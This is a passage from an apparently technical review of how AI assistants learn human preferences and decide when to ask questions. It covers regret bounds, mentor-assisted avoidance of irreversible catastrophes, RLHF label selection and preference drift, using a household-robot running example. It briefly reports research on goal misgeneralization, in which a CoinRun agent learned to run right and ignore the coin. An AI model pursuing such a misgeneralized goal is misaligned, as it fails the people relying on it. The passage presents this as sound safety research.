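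Jarne Ornia and colleagues also show that if an agent using Thompson sampling has already learned something by watching an expert, H falls by the amount of information it gained. If the robot had learned 3 of the 4 bits by watching the woman's own cook, the limit would only halve, from 200 to 100, because H is under the square root.

The bound assumes that the agent's prior fairly describes the people it will meet, because H and r_t are averages under that prior. It also assumes that preferences stay fixed. If they kept changing, new information could appear in every round and H could grow in proportion to T, in which case the bound would too.

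The limit on the ratio is just as important, because it means that whenever the agent is still losing value, it can learn a reasonable amount relative to that loss. If the woman moved abroad and left the robot to cook for her when it could no longer ask or watch her, it would gain no information and its ratio would be infinite. It could then lose the same amount of value every evening forever, with most of its 4 bits still to learn.

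Paid questions make this assumption doubtful even when the person is always available. As in the earlier example of an action with an unknown chance of success, each further answer about a recipe yields less information but has the same price, so the robot pays more per unit of information as it learns. Jeon and Van Roy could prove only that the average ratio grows no faster than √T. Replacing Γ with √T in the bound gives T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The total information in their problem is infinite, but this affects the bound much less, because the amount the robot can learn in T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T.

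In this problem, a limit on regret also limits the number of questions. Each question adds at least 1 to the robot's regret, so a robot whose expected regret is 200 asks at most 200 questions on average. If questions added no regret, the robot could ask one every evening, and a limit on regret would not limit the number of questions.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A robot whose regret grows with √T can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare or small enough. That is acceptable when the mistake is a disappointing curry, but not when it is recycling the woman's letters, which nobody can recover. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies such irreversible mistakes.

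In this model, the agent meets a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. The reward for an action is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent has to avoid catastrophe in every round, so its overall chance of getting through safely is the product of these rewards. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never sees the rewards, since in practice people only find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. An action that the mentor has shown to be safe in one situation is assumed to be nearly as safe in a very similar one.

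Plaut and colleagues first prove that this isn't enough. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

Suppose the agent asks 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds. Suppose also that the situations fall into a million equal sections, each with its own safe action, and that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about at least 99% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of only about one in four million, the agent makes roughly 50 million of them, so its chance of getting through all the rounds safely is about 4 in a million.

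The result changes if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues' agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks for help in some rounds at random, so that it keeps learning and its errors stay rare. It also asks whenever it has never seen the mentor take its proposed action in a similar enough situation, which keeps each error small. As T grows, its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero.

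But both can fall very slowly. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the proven limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in 10,000 rounds | Questions in 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 (22%) | 4.6 million (4.6%) |
| 2 | 4,000 (40%) | 16 million (16%) |
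| 10 | 8,000 (80%) | 64 million (64%) |

These are upper limits, and an agent in an easy environment could ask much less. But describing a real household takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that requests to a supervisor would become rare within any realistic period. The agent's safety also depends on the mentor's, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

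In the 2024 paper, the agent's actions can affect which situations come next, but its regret is measured against a mentor who faces the same situations. Regret therefore leaves out any harm the agent does by leading itself into more dangerous situations. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world that its actions permanently change, with no second attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this while both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than T. Like the 2024 agent, it relies on a mentor and on similarities between situations.

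Some errors are irreversible only for the agent. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table and can't pick it up. The paper's agent learns to avoid such states and asks for help if it reaches one. In simulated control tasks, it learned with less practice and fewer interventions than existing methods. Asking after the mistake works well enough here because a person can put the object back in a few seconds, but it wouldn't help with the letters.

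### Asking after the mistake

An agent can also waste a person's time by asking for help at the wrong moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent playing CoinRun, a video game in which it has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. Learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards is called goal misgeneralization.

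Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which had been trained with coins in varied places. They measured how often the first agent reached the coin at each rate of asking, over 1,000 levels. They didn't set a price for asking, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications, but a designer with a particular price in mind could use these results to choose a suitable rate.

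In the first version, the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. This worked better than never asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But it mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unexpected place. Asking at random moments did significantly better, probably because more of the help came early in the level. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image did about as well as asking at random.

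Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. A real assistant could not train on those levels. Both systems did far better than asking at random. One received the game's images, and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the game. It asked more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin, because in training the agent could earn its reward without detecting the coin.

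If this explanation is right, lowering the price of help would not solve the problem. The agent was unsure how to carry out the goal it had learned, but it had no doubts about the goal itself. A household robot in the same position might ask which recycling bin to use for the letters without asking whether they should be recycled.

### Learning to read a person's signals

In all these models, asking a question is separate from doing the work. In an assistance game, the person can also teach the robot through her ordinary actions, which may be useful in themselves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for a repeated version of the game.

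In each round, the woman has a preference that only she can see, and it may change between rounds. She acts first, perhaps by putting a mug or a glass on the table. The robot sees her action and responds, for example by making tea or pouring juice. Both then receive the same reward, which the robot can see. Asking carries no penalty of its own. Communication lowers the reward only when the clearest signal isn't the most useful action, such as when she puts out a mug she doesn't need.

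Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair with the best fixed way of signalling and responding in hindsight. Finding it can take an impractical amount of computation, so the algorithms are designed to achieve a fraction of its value, 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. If the best arrangement would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches only about 0.57, so a pair with low regret in this sense can still lose about 0.33 per round indefinitely.

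The 63% comes from a form of diminishing returns. As the pair gain more signals, the value of adding a particular new signal with its own response can fall but never rise, because the woman uses it only if it gets her something better than her existing signals do. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and it lets an efficient algorithm achieve at least a known fraction of the best result.

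The woman and the robot also have to learn to understand each other without a common plan. In the first algorithm, she changes her way of signalling only about √T times over T rounds, and the robot relearns its responses after each change. A learner that has to adapt p times loses about √(T × p), so with √T changes the pair lose about T^(3/4), leaving out other factors. If they agree on a code beforehand, she can spell out the new responses through a short series of actions, so the robot doesn't have to find them by trial and error and the loss falls to about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss is about 1,000 without the code and about 100 with it.

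Real people are unlikely to follow the woman's half of either algorithm, which involves solving an optimisation problem in every round. The guarantees also require her preferences for every round to be settled before the game starts, so her preferences can vary between rounds but can't depend on what the robot does.

The robot learns what a mug on the table means and makes fewer and fewer mistakes about it. But her preference can change every round, so the robot can never stop checking the table each evening to find out what she wants.

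## A system that chooses its own questions

The robot learning about tea and coffee could only repeat one question, but most assistants can choose what to ask. An agent that chooses well will usually run out of useful questions sooner.

### Seven questions or two hundred

Suppose the household robot is trying to learn how hot the woman can take her curry. It uses a chilli scale from 0 to 100 and considers every limit equally likely. It can give her a spoonful of sauce and ask whether it is too hot, and we assume for now that she always answers correctly. The robot should start at 50, because either answer rules out half the scale, and then keep halving the remaining range. After seven questions the range is 100/128, or about 0.8 points wide, so the robot knows her limit to within 1% of the scale.

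Now suppose the heat of each spoonful is random. After n questions, the range containing her limit is 200/(n + 2) points wide on average, so the robot needs 198 questions to narrow the average to one point. Most of those questions teach the robot nothing because it can already predict her answer. After 50 spoonfuls, the next one has only about a 4% chance of landing in the range still in doubt.

The robot's best guess is the middle of the remaining range. Before it asks anything, that guess misses her limit by 25 points on average. The table shows how much each question reduces the average miss.

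| Question | Reduction if the robot chooses the spoonful | Reduction if chance does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The first three questions the robot chooses are worth more than random ones, but from the fourth onwards its choices are worth less than random ones, because it has less left to find out.

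Suppose the woman loses 1 unit per dinner for each point of error, and 10 units for each question. Over 100 dinners, the robot should ask 7 questions if it can choose them, and 20 if they're random and it has to fix the number in advance. It misses her limit by an average of 0.2 points with the 7 chosen questions and 2.3 points with the 20 random ones. Over 10,000 dinners, it should ask 14 questions if it can choose them and 222 if they're random. The number of chosen questions grows with the logarithm of the number of dinners, as it did for tea or coffee, while the number of random ones grows with the square root.

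Each halving question yields exactly one bit of information but is worth half as much as the one before. Someone who measured only information would therefore see no diminishing returns.

### Answers that are sometimes wrong

If the woman answers correctly only 80% of the time, a halving question gives about 0.28 bits of information. Finding the right point out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so the robot needs at least 24 questions on average. It should still ask about the strength it thinks is equally likely to be above or below her limit, but because earlier answers may be wrong, it sometimes has to return to strengths it had nearly ruled out. Choosing its questions still helps a lot, because locating her limit ten times more precisely takes only about 12 more questions, whereas with random questions the robot would need roughly ten times as many in total.

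This assumes that she is equally reliable everywhere on the scale, but she is more likely to hesitate over a sauce close to her limit. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about a sauce 15 points from her limit, 73% of the time at 5 points, and is guessing at the limit itself. The robot then needs roughly 100 well-placed questions, or 500 random ones, to get its typical error down to one point. Choosing questions is only about five times as efficient, and the ratio no longer grows as the robot becomes more precise, because halving the error takes four times as many questions either way.

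How the robot asks a question also affects how reliably people can answer it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its passenger likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. The car could halve the range by asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but she couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

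The car could split the range at the same point by offering 20 or 30 mph. Suppose each mph away from her favourite speed lowers the value of the ride by 1, and she picks an option that is better by d with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of noisy choice. She then picks the better of 24.9 and 25.1 mph only 55% of the time, and her answer yields about 0.007 bits of information. The choice between 20 and 30 mph yields about 0.76 bits, over a hundred times as much.

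### When later questions are expected to add less

Choosing the best next question is much easier than planning a whole series of them, because the best second question depends on the first answer. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition under which an agent can safely choose one question at a time. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected gain from question q when the agent already has the answers ψ. The condition is that

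Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly some more. In other words, no further answers, whatever they turn out to be, can make a question more useful than it was before.

If answers also never reduce the total score on average, a greedy agent, which always asks the question with the highest expected gain, achieves at least 63% of the score of the best plan of the same length. The condition also means that if no question is worth asking now, none will be worth asking later.

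Whether the condition holds depends on how the agent scores its questions. Suppose the woman's favourite tea is Assam with probability 0.9, Darjeeling with probability 0.05 and Earl Grey with probability 0.05. The robot can ask about one tea at a time, and she always answers correctly. At the start, "Is it Darjeeling?" has an expected information gain of 0.29 bits. If the robot first asks about Assam and she says no, the expected gain from the Darjeeling question rises to 1 bit. So information gain fails the condition even when every answer is correct.

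The robot could instead score a question by how much of its original probability it expects the question to rule out, and this score passes. The Darjeeling question's score falls from 0.095 at the start to 0.05 after she has said no to Assam, because most of the original probability has already been ruled out.

Information gain does satisfy a weaker condition, ordinary submodularity, which averages over the earlier answers, if her errors on different questions are independent. There is only a 10% chance that she says no to Assam, so the Darjeeling question is expected to add 0.1 bits after the Assam question, less than the 0.29 bits it adds alone. The tea-or-coffee robot's next question was also expected to add less, even though it could become more informative after a surprising reply.

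Information gain can fail even the weaker condition if one answer helps the robot interpret another. Suppose the robot doesn't know what the woman means by "mild". Learning what she means tells it nothing about what she likes, but until it knows, it can't learn much from hearing that she likes her food mild.

The value of information can fail both conditions for a simpler reason. Suppose the robot could book a table at a seafood restaurant that only seats people outdoors. The woman has a one-half chance of liking seafood and, independently, a one-half chance of liking to eat outdoors. The booking is worth 10 if she likes both and −10 otherwise, so the robot should not book without asking. If it learns only that she likes seafood, the booking is worth 0 on average, which is no better than not booking, so that question alone is worth nothing. The same is true of asking only about eating outdoors.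 Asking both questions is worth 2.5, because there is a one-quarter chance that she likes both and the robot can make a booking worth 10.

If each question lowers the payoff by 1, a robot that looks only one question ahead asks neither. A robot that plans ahead asks about seafood, and asks about the terrace only if she says yes. On average, its questions lower the payoff by 1.5 and the answers raise it by 2.5.

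### A rule for when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues built a greedy system based on information gain. Their robot shows a person two or more movements, such as two ways of driving past another car, and asks which she prefers. It assumes that she scores a movement by adding up features, such as speed and distance from other cars, with weights ω that the robot has to learn. It scores each possible question by

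I = H(answer | the robot's beliefs) − E[H(answer | ω)]

where H is entropy. The first term is how unsure the robot is about her answer. The second is how unsure she would be herself, averaged over the weights she might have. The best question is therefore one that the robot can't answer for her but that she can answer easily.

An older method, called volume removal, is much like the score that counts ruled-out probability. It has a guarantee for greedy choice, but it ignores the second term, and Bıyık and colleagues show that this can make it choose useless questions. If the robot shows two identical movements, the person has to guess, so each answer has a probability of one half under every hypothesis. Volume removal gives this question the highest possible score, for removing half the volume, although the robot learns nothing. Its guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the robot will learn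 much. Information gain gives the same question a score of zero, but it has no such guarantee.

The robot then subtracts a penalty for the question, which can reflect how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. It asks the question with the highest net score. According to the paper's stopping theorem, the robot should stop if and only if the highest net score is negative.

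The proof relies on submodularity, which implies that a list of questions yields at most the sum of the information each would yield if the robot asked it now. So if no single question is worth asking now, no list of them is either. But this argument applies only to lists that the robot fixes in advance, and the robot can choose each question after hearing the previous answer.

In the three-tea example, suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best first question, about Assam, yields 0.47 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. If it asks anyway, it loses 0.03 bits on that question. But 10% of the time she says no, and the robot can then ask about Darjeeling for a net gain of 0.5 bits. The plan is worth about 0.02 bits overall, so stopping was a small mistake. The theorem supports stopping for a robot that chooses questions greedily, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer plan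 that would be worthwhile.

The rule also measures the penalty for asking a question in bits, so somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. The rule doesn't include the horizon, so a robot that will cook one dinner and a robot that will cook 10,000 would stop at the same point unless the designer gave them different penalties. With error-free answers, a robot halving the chilli scale at a penalty of 0.5 bits per question would never stop, because each question yields a whole bit. A real robot stops because of its model of the person, in which she guesses once the options are too similar to tell apart, so the information gain falls towards zero. Stopping there is a problem only if the difference still matters to her, as with regular and decaffeinated coffee.

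### How the rule did in tests

In user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

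Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated people. They used 100 simulated users to set the basic cost of a question at a level where the robot's estimates had stopped improving much, then tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point where its total information gain minus total cost was highest. The rule worked as intended in these tests, but stopping at the best point on the robot's own score may still mean asking too many or too few questions for the person it serves. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which presented the method a year earlier, acknowledges that the method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person.

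A robot can also ask fewer questions if it first watches a person do the task. A comparison between two options yields at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows the robot what the person does at every step (Bıyık, 2022, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*). In simulations, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot that had seen none learned from 30 in the driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. With the arm, three demonstrations helped less than one, because good demonstrations were harder to give and the extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

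### Asking when the next action depends on the answer

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks questions during a task and chooses them by their value of information. It trains in advance on many versions of the task, each with different preferences, so it can estimate how good an action would be for each kind of person. Each question asks the person to choose between two actions. At every step, the robot calculates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its expected performance, and it asks the best question only if the improvement exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

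(The formula printed in the paper picks the best action separately for each possible preference and then averages. That average is the same before and after a question, so the formula always gives zero. The calculation should average over preferences first and then pick the best action.)

In a driving simulation, 22 people each supervised the car on five drives with each of three methods for deciding when to ask them a question. With one method, the car asked when the value of information was high. With another, it asked when it was very uncertain about the value of its best action, and with the third, it asked at random moments. The speed figures cover only the people who cared more about speed than about which lane the car used.

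| When the car asked | Questions asked | Repeats of the previous question | Gap from preferred speed | Rating for asking at important moments, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer was valuable | 8.24 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.32 |
| When it was uncertain | 10.33 | 8.51 | 14.7% | 4.00 |
| At random | 8.81 | 1.03 | 11.3% | 4.23 |

Most questions from the car that asked when its uncertainty was above a threshold repeated the one it had just asked, probably because the answer left its uncertainty above that threshold. The value-based car had no reason to ask again if a second answer wouldn't change what it did. The value-based method also scored higher with fewer questions in a simulation where a robot arm had to push a block to a place that only the person knew. Myers and colleagues then transferred the method to a real arm, with a simulated expert answering the questions.

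These results show that timing questions by their value works better than timing them by uncertainty, but Myers and colleagues didn't compare value-based timing with the information-gain method. The two methods also suit different situations. Bıyık and colleagues' robot learns a person's preferences before it starts work, so it may ask about situations that never arise. The value-based car waits to ask until it has to choose between, say, slowing down and overtaking, so it needs an immediate answer, which may be impractical in city traffic.

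The car also assumes that it will never ask again during the drive, so it could miss pairs of questions like the ones about seafood and the terrace. A second approximation has the opposite effect, because it makes the car overestimate how well it will do later in situations where different people would want different things. Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors may partly cancel out, but they leave the theory for future work.

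### Which responses to show people

Companies that train language models collect far more answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and each choice is a label. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually show people two responses that the language model generated at random, so they may need fewer labels if they choose the pairs more carefully.

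*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that they can. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano generated 100 responses and the system chose two to compare. The system measured its uncertainty by how much the predictions of ten small reward models differed. One method, "infomax", chose the pair for which the predictions differed most. Another, "double Thompson sampling", picked one of the ten models at random and took the response it scored highest, then repeated the process to get a second response.

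Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels, using only about a tenth as many. The recipe-cooking robot never asked anything under Thompson sampling, but that can't happen here because every round includes a question. Infomax did very well at first and later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept seeking information whether or not that information helped to find good responses. For example, it could use labels to work out exactly how bad a poor response was.

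Two years later, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) described a larger experiment, which used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing. It compared a new method with offline RLHF, which collects all the labels on the original model's responses before training begins. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched the performance that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The paper reports that earlier work on choosing pairs had achieved gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

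Choosing better questions accounts for only part of this gain. The new method also updates the language model after every 64 labels, so people always compare responses from the current version. The system then writes 16 responses to each prompt and shows the pair on which its 100 reward models disagree most. This is essentially infomax, which had fallen behind in 2024. It may do better here because the language model improves during training, so fewer of the 16 responses are too poor to be worth learning about. Asghari and colleagues didn't test double Thompson sampling, so their experiment doesn't show which method is better.

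Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. It extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. They fitted both curves with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b

where w is how often the trained model's response beats the original model's, n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. The formula assumes that w approaches 100% as labels accumulate, so it rules out a plateau in advance.

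Even this optimistic formula has diminishing returns, because each further reduction in the share of losses requires multiplying the number of labels by a fixed factor. The reported gains of 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at a million imply that an improvement requiring 100 times as many labels with offline RLHF would require about 8 times as many with the new method. Better questions make the early labels much more useful, but a label added to a million others would still help far less than one of the first thousand.

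### A plateau in the method or a limit in the answers

When more labels stop helping, the training method may be failing to use them, or people may have no more information to give. A better method can make new labels useful again only in the first case.

Several plateaus in this research come from the method. In the 2024 experiment, results eventually levelled off for every way of choosing pairs, and Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reward models. These were small networks attached to a language model that didn't change during training. They also trained only on the most recent 3,200 labels. The final system could only pick the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, so it could never produce an answer that Nano wouldn't write.

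Asghari and colleagues found an even clearer case in earlier methods that updated the language model continually. The model's performance improved for a while and then collapsed, although the labels were as good as before. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented the collapse. They also cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that current RLHF techniques gained very little from a large increase in preference data. The tenfold gain from a different method suggests that the techniques were at least part of the reason Hou and colleagues saw so little improvement.

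But neither of these experiments could have found a limit to what people know, because no people took part. Both simulated the person choosing with a large reward model trained on real human choices. The model gave each response a definite score, unaffected by fatigue or confusion. Both experiments also used this simulator to judge the final results, so they show how well a system can learn the simulator's preferences.

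Noise alone doesn't create a limit of this kind. If Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator judged the same pair of responses twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average. Even someone who knew its preferences exactly could therefore predict at most about 75% of its choices. But enough labels would reveal which response it preferred on average, just as repeated answers eventually revealed whether the woman preferred tea. Dwaracherla and colleagues treat this noise mainly as disagreement between different raters, so a system trained on it learns what suits the group. It can't learn what suits a particular person from more labels of the same kind.

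An AI can learn only so much from comparisons that people can't judge. If two long mathematical proofs look equally convincing to the raters and one contains a subtle mistake, a million more comparisons may not reveal which is correct. Asghari and colleagues expect people to find such comparisons too hard as AI systems improve. They suggest that an AI could ask an easier question, such as whether a particular reason for preferring one proof is valid. The AI may learn more from this than from collecting more answers to the original question.

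The little evidence from real people is ambiguous. Before using their simulator, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested it on human choices that weren't in its training data. It correctly predicted 75.5% of the choices about which response was more helpful. The other 24.5% could reflect patterns the simulator failed to learn, or cases where people disagreed or were close to guessing. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish these explanations, as long as they hadn't changed their minds.

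## People whose preferences change

So far, the household robot has mostly been learning preferences that stay the same. Once it was sure enough that the woman preferred tea, it never had to ask again. But people's preferences can also drift, that is, change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Old answers then go out of date, which gives the robot a reason to keep asking. If the drift is fast enough, though, even new answers can go out of date too soon to be useful.

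### How long an answer stays useful

Suppose the woman is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and each night she switches to the other with probability h. A correct drink is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The robot can ask her in the morning which she wants, and she always answers correctly, but asking subtracts c from this value. The robot gets no other evidence.

If the last answer still holds today with probability p, it holds tomorrow with probability p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h. The distance between this probability and one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2h every day. After k days, the chance that the answer still holds is

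½ + ½ × (1 − 2h)ᵏ

With h at 0.01, this is 91% after 10 days, 75% after 34 days and 57% after 100 days.

A robot that never asks is right half the time. An answer therefore adds ½ × (1 − 2h)ᵏ to the value of the drink k days later. Adding this up over all future days gives

½ × [1 + (1 − 2h) + (1 − 2h)² + …] = 1/(4h)

So one answer is worth at most 25 drinks when h is 0.01. If asking a question sacrifices the value of 5 drinks, no question is worth asking once h exceeds 0.05, even if the robot will serve her forever.

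Drift affects the value of a single answer in the same way as discounting. If a preference flips with probability 0.01 a day, an answer about it is worth as much as an answer about a fixed preference would be to a robot with a discount factor of 0.98.

### How often to ask

Suppose the robot asks every n days. If drift is slow, the chance that it serves the wrong drink k days after an answer is about h × k. Over the n days until the next question, these chances add up to about hn²/2. The average loss per day, including the price of the question, is therefore about

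c/n + hn/2

Asking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when

n = √(2c/h)

At c = 0.5 and h = 0.01, the square-root formula gives a best gap of 10 days between questions. The exact calculation gives 11 days, but the two are almost equally good. Because of the square root, the robot should ask twice as often only when drift is four times as fast.

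The robot can go wrong here by valuing each question as if it were the last. Two days after an answer, a new one would be worth 0.99 over the whole future if the robot never asked again, which is more than the 0.5 it loses by asking. A robot that reasoned this way would ask every two days and earn 0.745 a day after subtracting the 0.5 for each question, compared with 0.907 if it asked every ten days. Looking only one question ahead made the robot stop too early in earlier examples, but here it makes the robot ask too often, because the robot credits each answer with benefits that the next answer would have provided anyway.

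The square-root rule works only while the gap is much shorter than the time an answer lasts. The table shows the exact best gaps at a price of 5.

| Chance of a flip each day | Most that one answer can be worth | Best gap between questions | Net gain per day over never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,500 | 323 days | 0.469 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 107 days | 0.404 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 41 days | 0.221 |
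| 0.02 | 12.5 | 34 days | 0.129 |
| 0.04 | 6.25 | 36 days | 0.026 |
| 0.05 or more | 5 or less | never ask | 0 |

As a person's preferences change faster, the robot should ask more often, then slightly less often, and eventually not at all. So a robot that rarely asks may be serving someone whose preferences hardly ever change, or someone whose preferences change too fast to be worth following.

When asking is worthwhile at all, the total number of questions grows in proportion to the horizon. A robot that asks every 10 days asks 10 questions in 100 days and 1,000 in 10,000 days. For a fixed preference, the number grows with the logarithm of the horizon, or with its square root when the options could be nearly tied.

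If her answers are unreliable, the robot must also decide how much weight to give old ones. At h = 0.01, an answer that was 80% reliable when she gave it is only about 65% reliable 34 days later. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) studied a similar problem for a seller learning about changing demand. In their method, the seller gradually discounts older observations when demand changes smoothly, and repeatedly tests for a shift when it changes in bursts.

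A simpler remedy is to start exploring again after a change. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) suggests this for a robot that learns which facts a human operator wants to hear. The operator scores every message, so a drop in scores could reveal that her interests have changed. The drinks robot gets no feedback between questions, so it has to ask before it has any sign of a change.

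### When drift ends the experiments

An agent that learns by trying things faces a similar choice, but it gives up the rewards of its usual action when it experiments. In *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999), Keller and Rady analyse a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random. They find two very different kinds of best policy, depending on how fast demand switches and how heavily the firm discounts future profits. In one, the firm experiments to an extreme degree and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually becomes "trapped" using only some of its available actions.

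A version of the earlier coffee experiment shows how an agent can get trapped. Suppose tea pleases the woman on 70% of days. Coffee pleases her on 90% of days during a coffee phase and 30% of other days. The robot learns about coffee only by serving it, and its discount factor is 0.9 per day.

If her phase changes with probability 0.01 a day, the robot goes back to tea after one or two disappointing cups of coffee. As time passes, its estimate of the probability that she is in a coffee phase rises back towards one half, and it eventually tries coffee again. If her preference were fixed, a few bad cups could end the experiment for good, so slow drift can restart learning that would otherwise have stopped.

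If her phase changes with probability 0.2 a day, a good cup reveals too little about the following days. Even a robot that starts out knowing she is in a coffee phase soon switches to tea and never goes back. Coffee would please her more on about half of all days, but the robot would lose more by finding out which days those are than it would gain.

In Keller and Rady's model, a small change in the switching rate or discount rate can make the best policy jump between extreme and moderate experimentation. A designer who slightly misjudged how fast people's preferences change could therefore build an assistant that experiments far too much or far too little.

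### Information that perishes

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) argues that an agent should consider how long information will stay useful, which the paper calls its durability, before giving up reward to get it. In the paper's main example, a player tosses one of two coins each round and wins $1 for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but before each new round there is a 99% chance that the dealer swaps it for a new one of unknown type.

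One toss reveals which type the second coin is, but by the next round that information is almost certainly out of date. The player should therefore always toss the first coin, which wins 99 cents a round on average. Thompson sampling picks the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, because there is always a good chance that it is the better one, and so wins at most 75 cents a round on average. Although Thompson sampling never asked a question in the recipe example, here it keeps tossing the second coin and getting information that it can't use.

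Trying the second coin pays only if the dealer swaps it in fewer than about 1% of rounds. When it lands heads, it earns only 1 cent more than the first coin does on average, and when it lands tails, it costs the player 99 cents. A run of heads therefore has to last about 200 rounds on average to make up for the losses from tails.

Liu and colleagues propose a method called predictive sampling. The agent imagines one possible sequence of all future rewards, works out what that sequence would imply about today's rewards, and picks the action that looks best. If the dealer swaps the second coin nearly every round, its future tosses reveal little about today's coin. The agent's estimate for that coin stays between about 25% and 75%, so the agent always tosses the first coin. When nothing changes over time, the method behaves exactly like Thompson sampling. In simulations with two options whose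 average rewards drifted at various speeds, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in all 15 combinations tested. But the agents knew the rates of drift in advance, which an assistant in a new household would not.

Liu and colleagues also show how drift changes the amount there is to learn. If a preference is fixed, the agent can learn at most the entropy of its prior, which is 1 bit for tea or coffee. If the preference flips with probability 0.01 a day, each day adds uncertainty of about 0.08 bits, or 29 bits a year.

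Only some of this helps predict what she will want later. Suppose the robot has seen her preference on every day up to yesterday. If h is 0.01, seeing it again today provides about 0.06 bits about her future preferences. This rises to 0.21 bits if h is 0.1, but falls to 0.00007 bits if h is 0.495, which matches the rate of change in the coin game. At that rate, each day brings almost a full bit of new uncertainty, but today's preference barely helps predict tomorrow's.

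Regret also behaves differently when preferences change. Liu and colleagues prove that in some drifting environments, every agent's regret grows in proportion to time. They measure regret against an agent that knows all future rewards, which no real agent could match. A good agent there keeps its average regret small but can't make it shrink to zero.

### Changes that are not random

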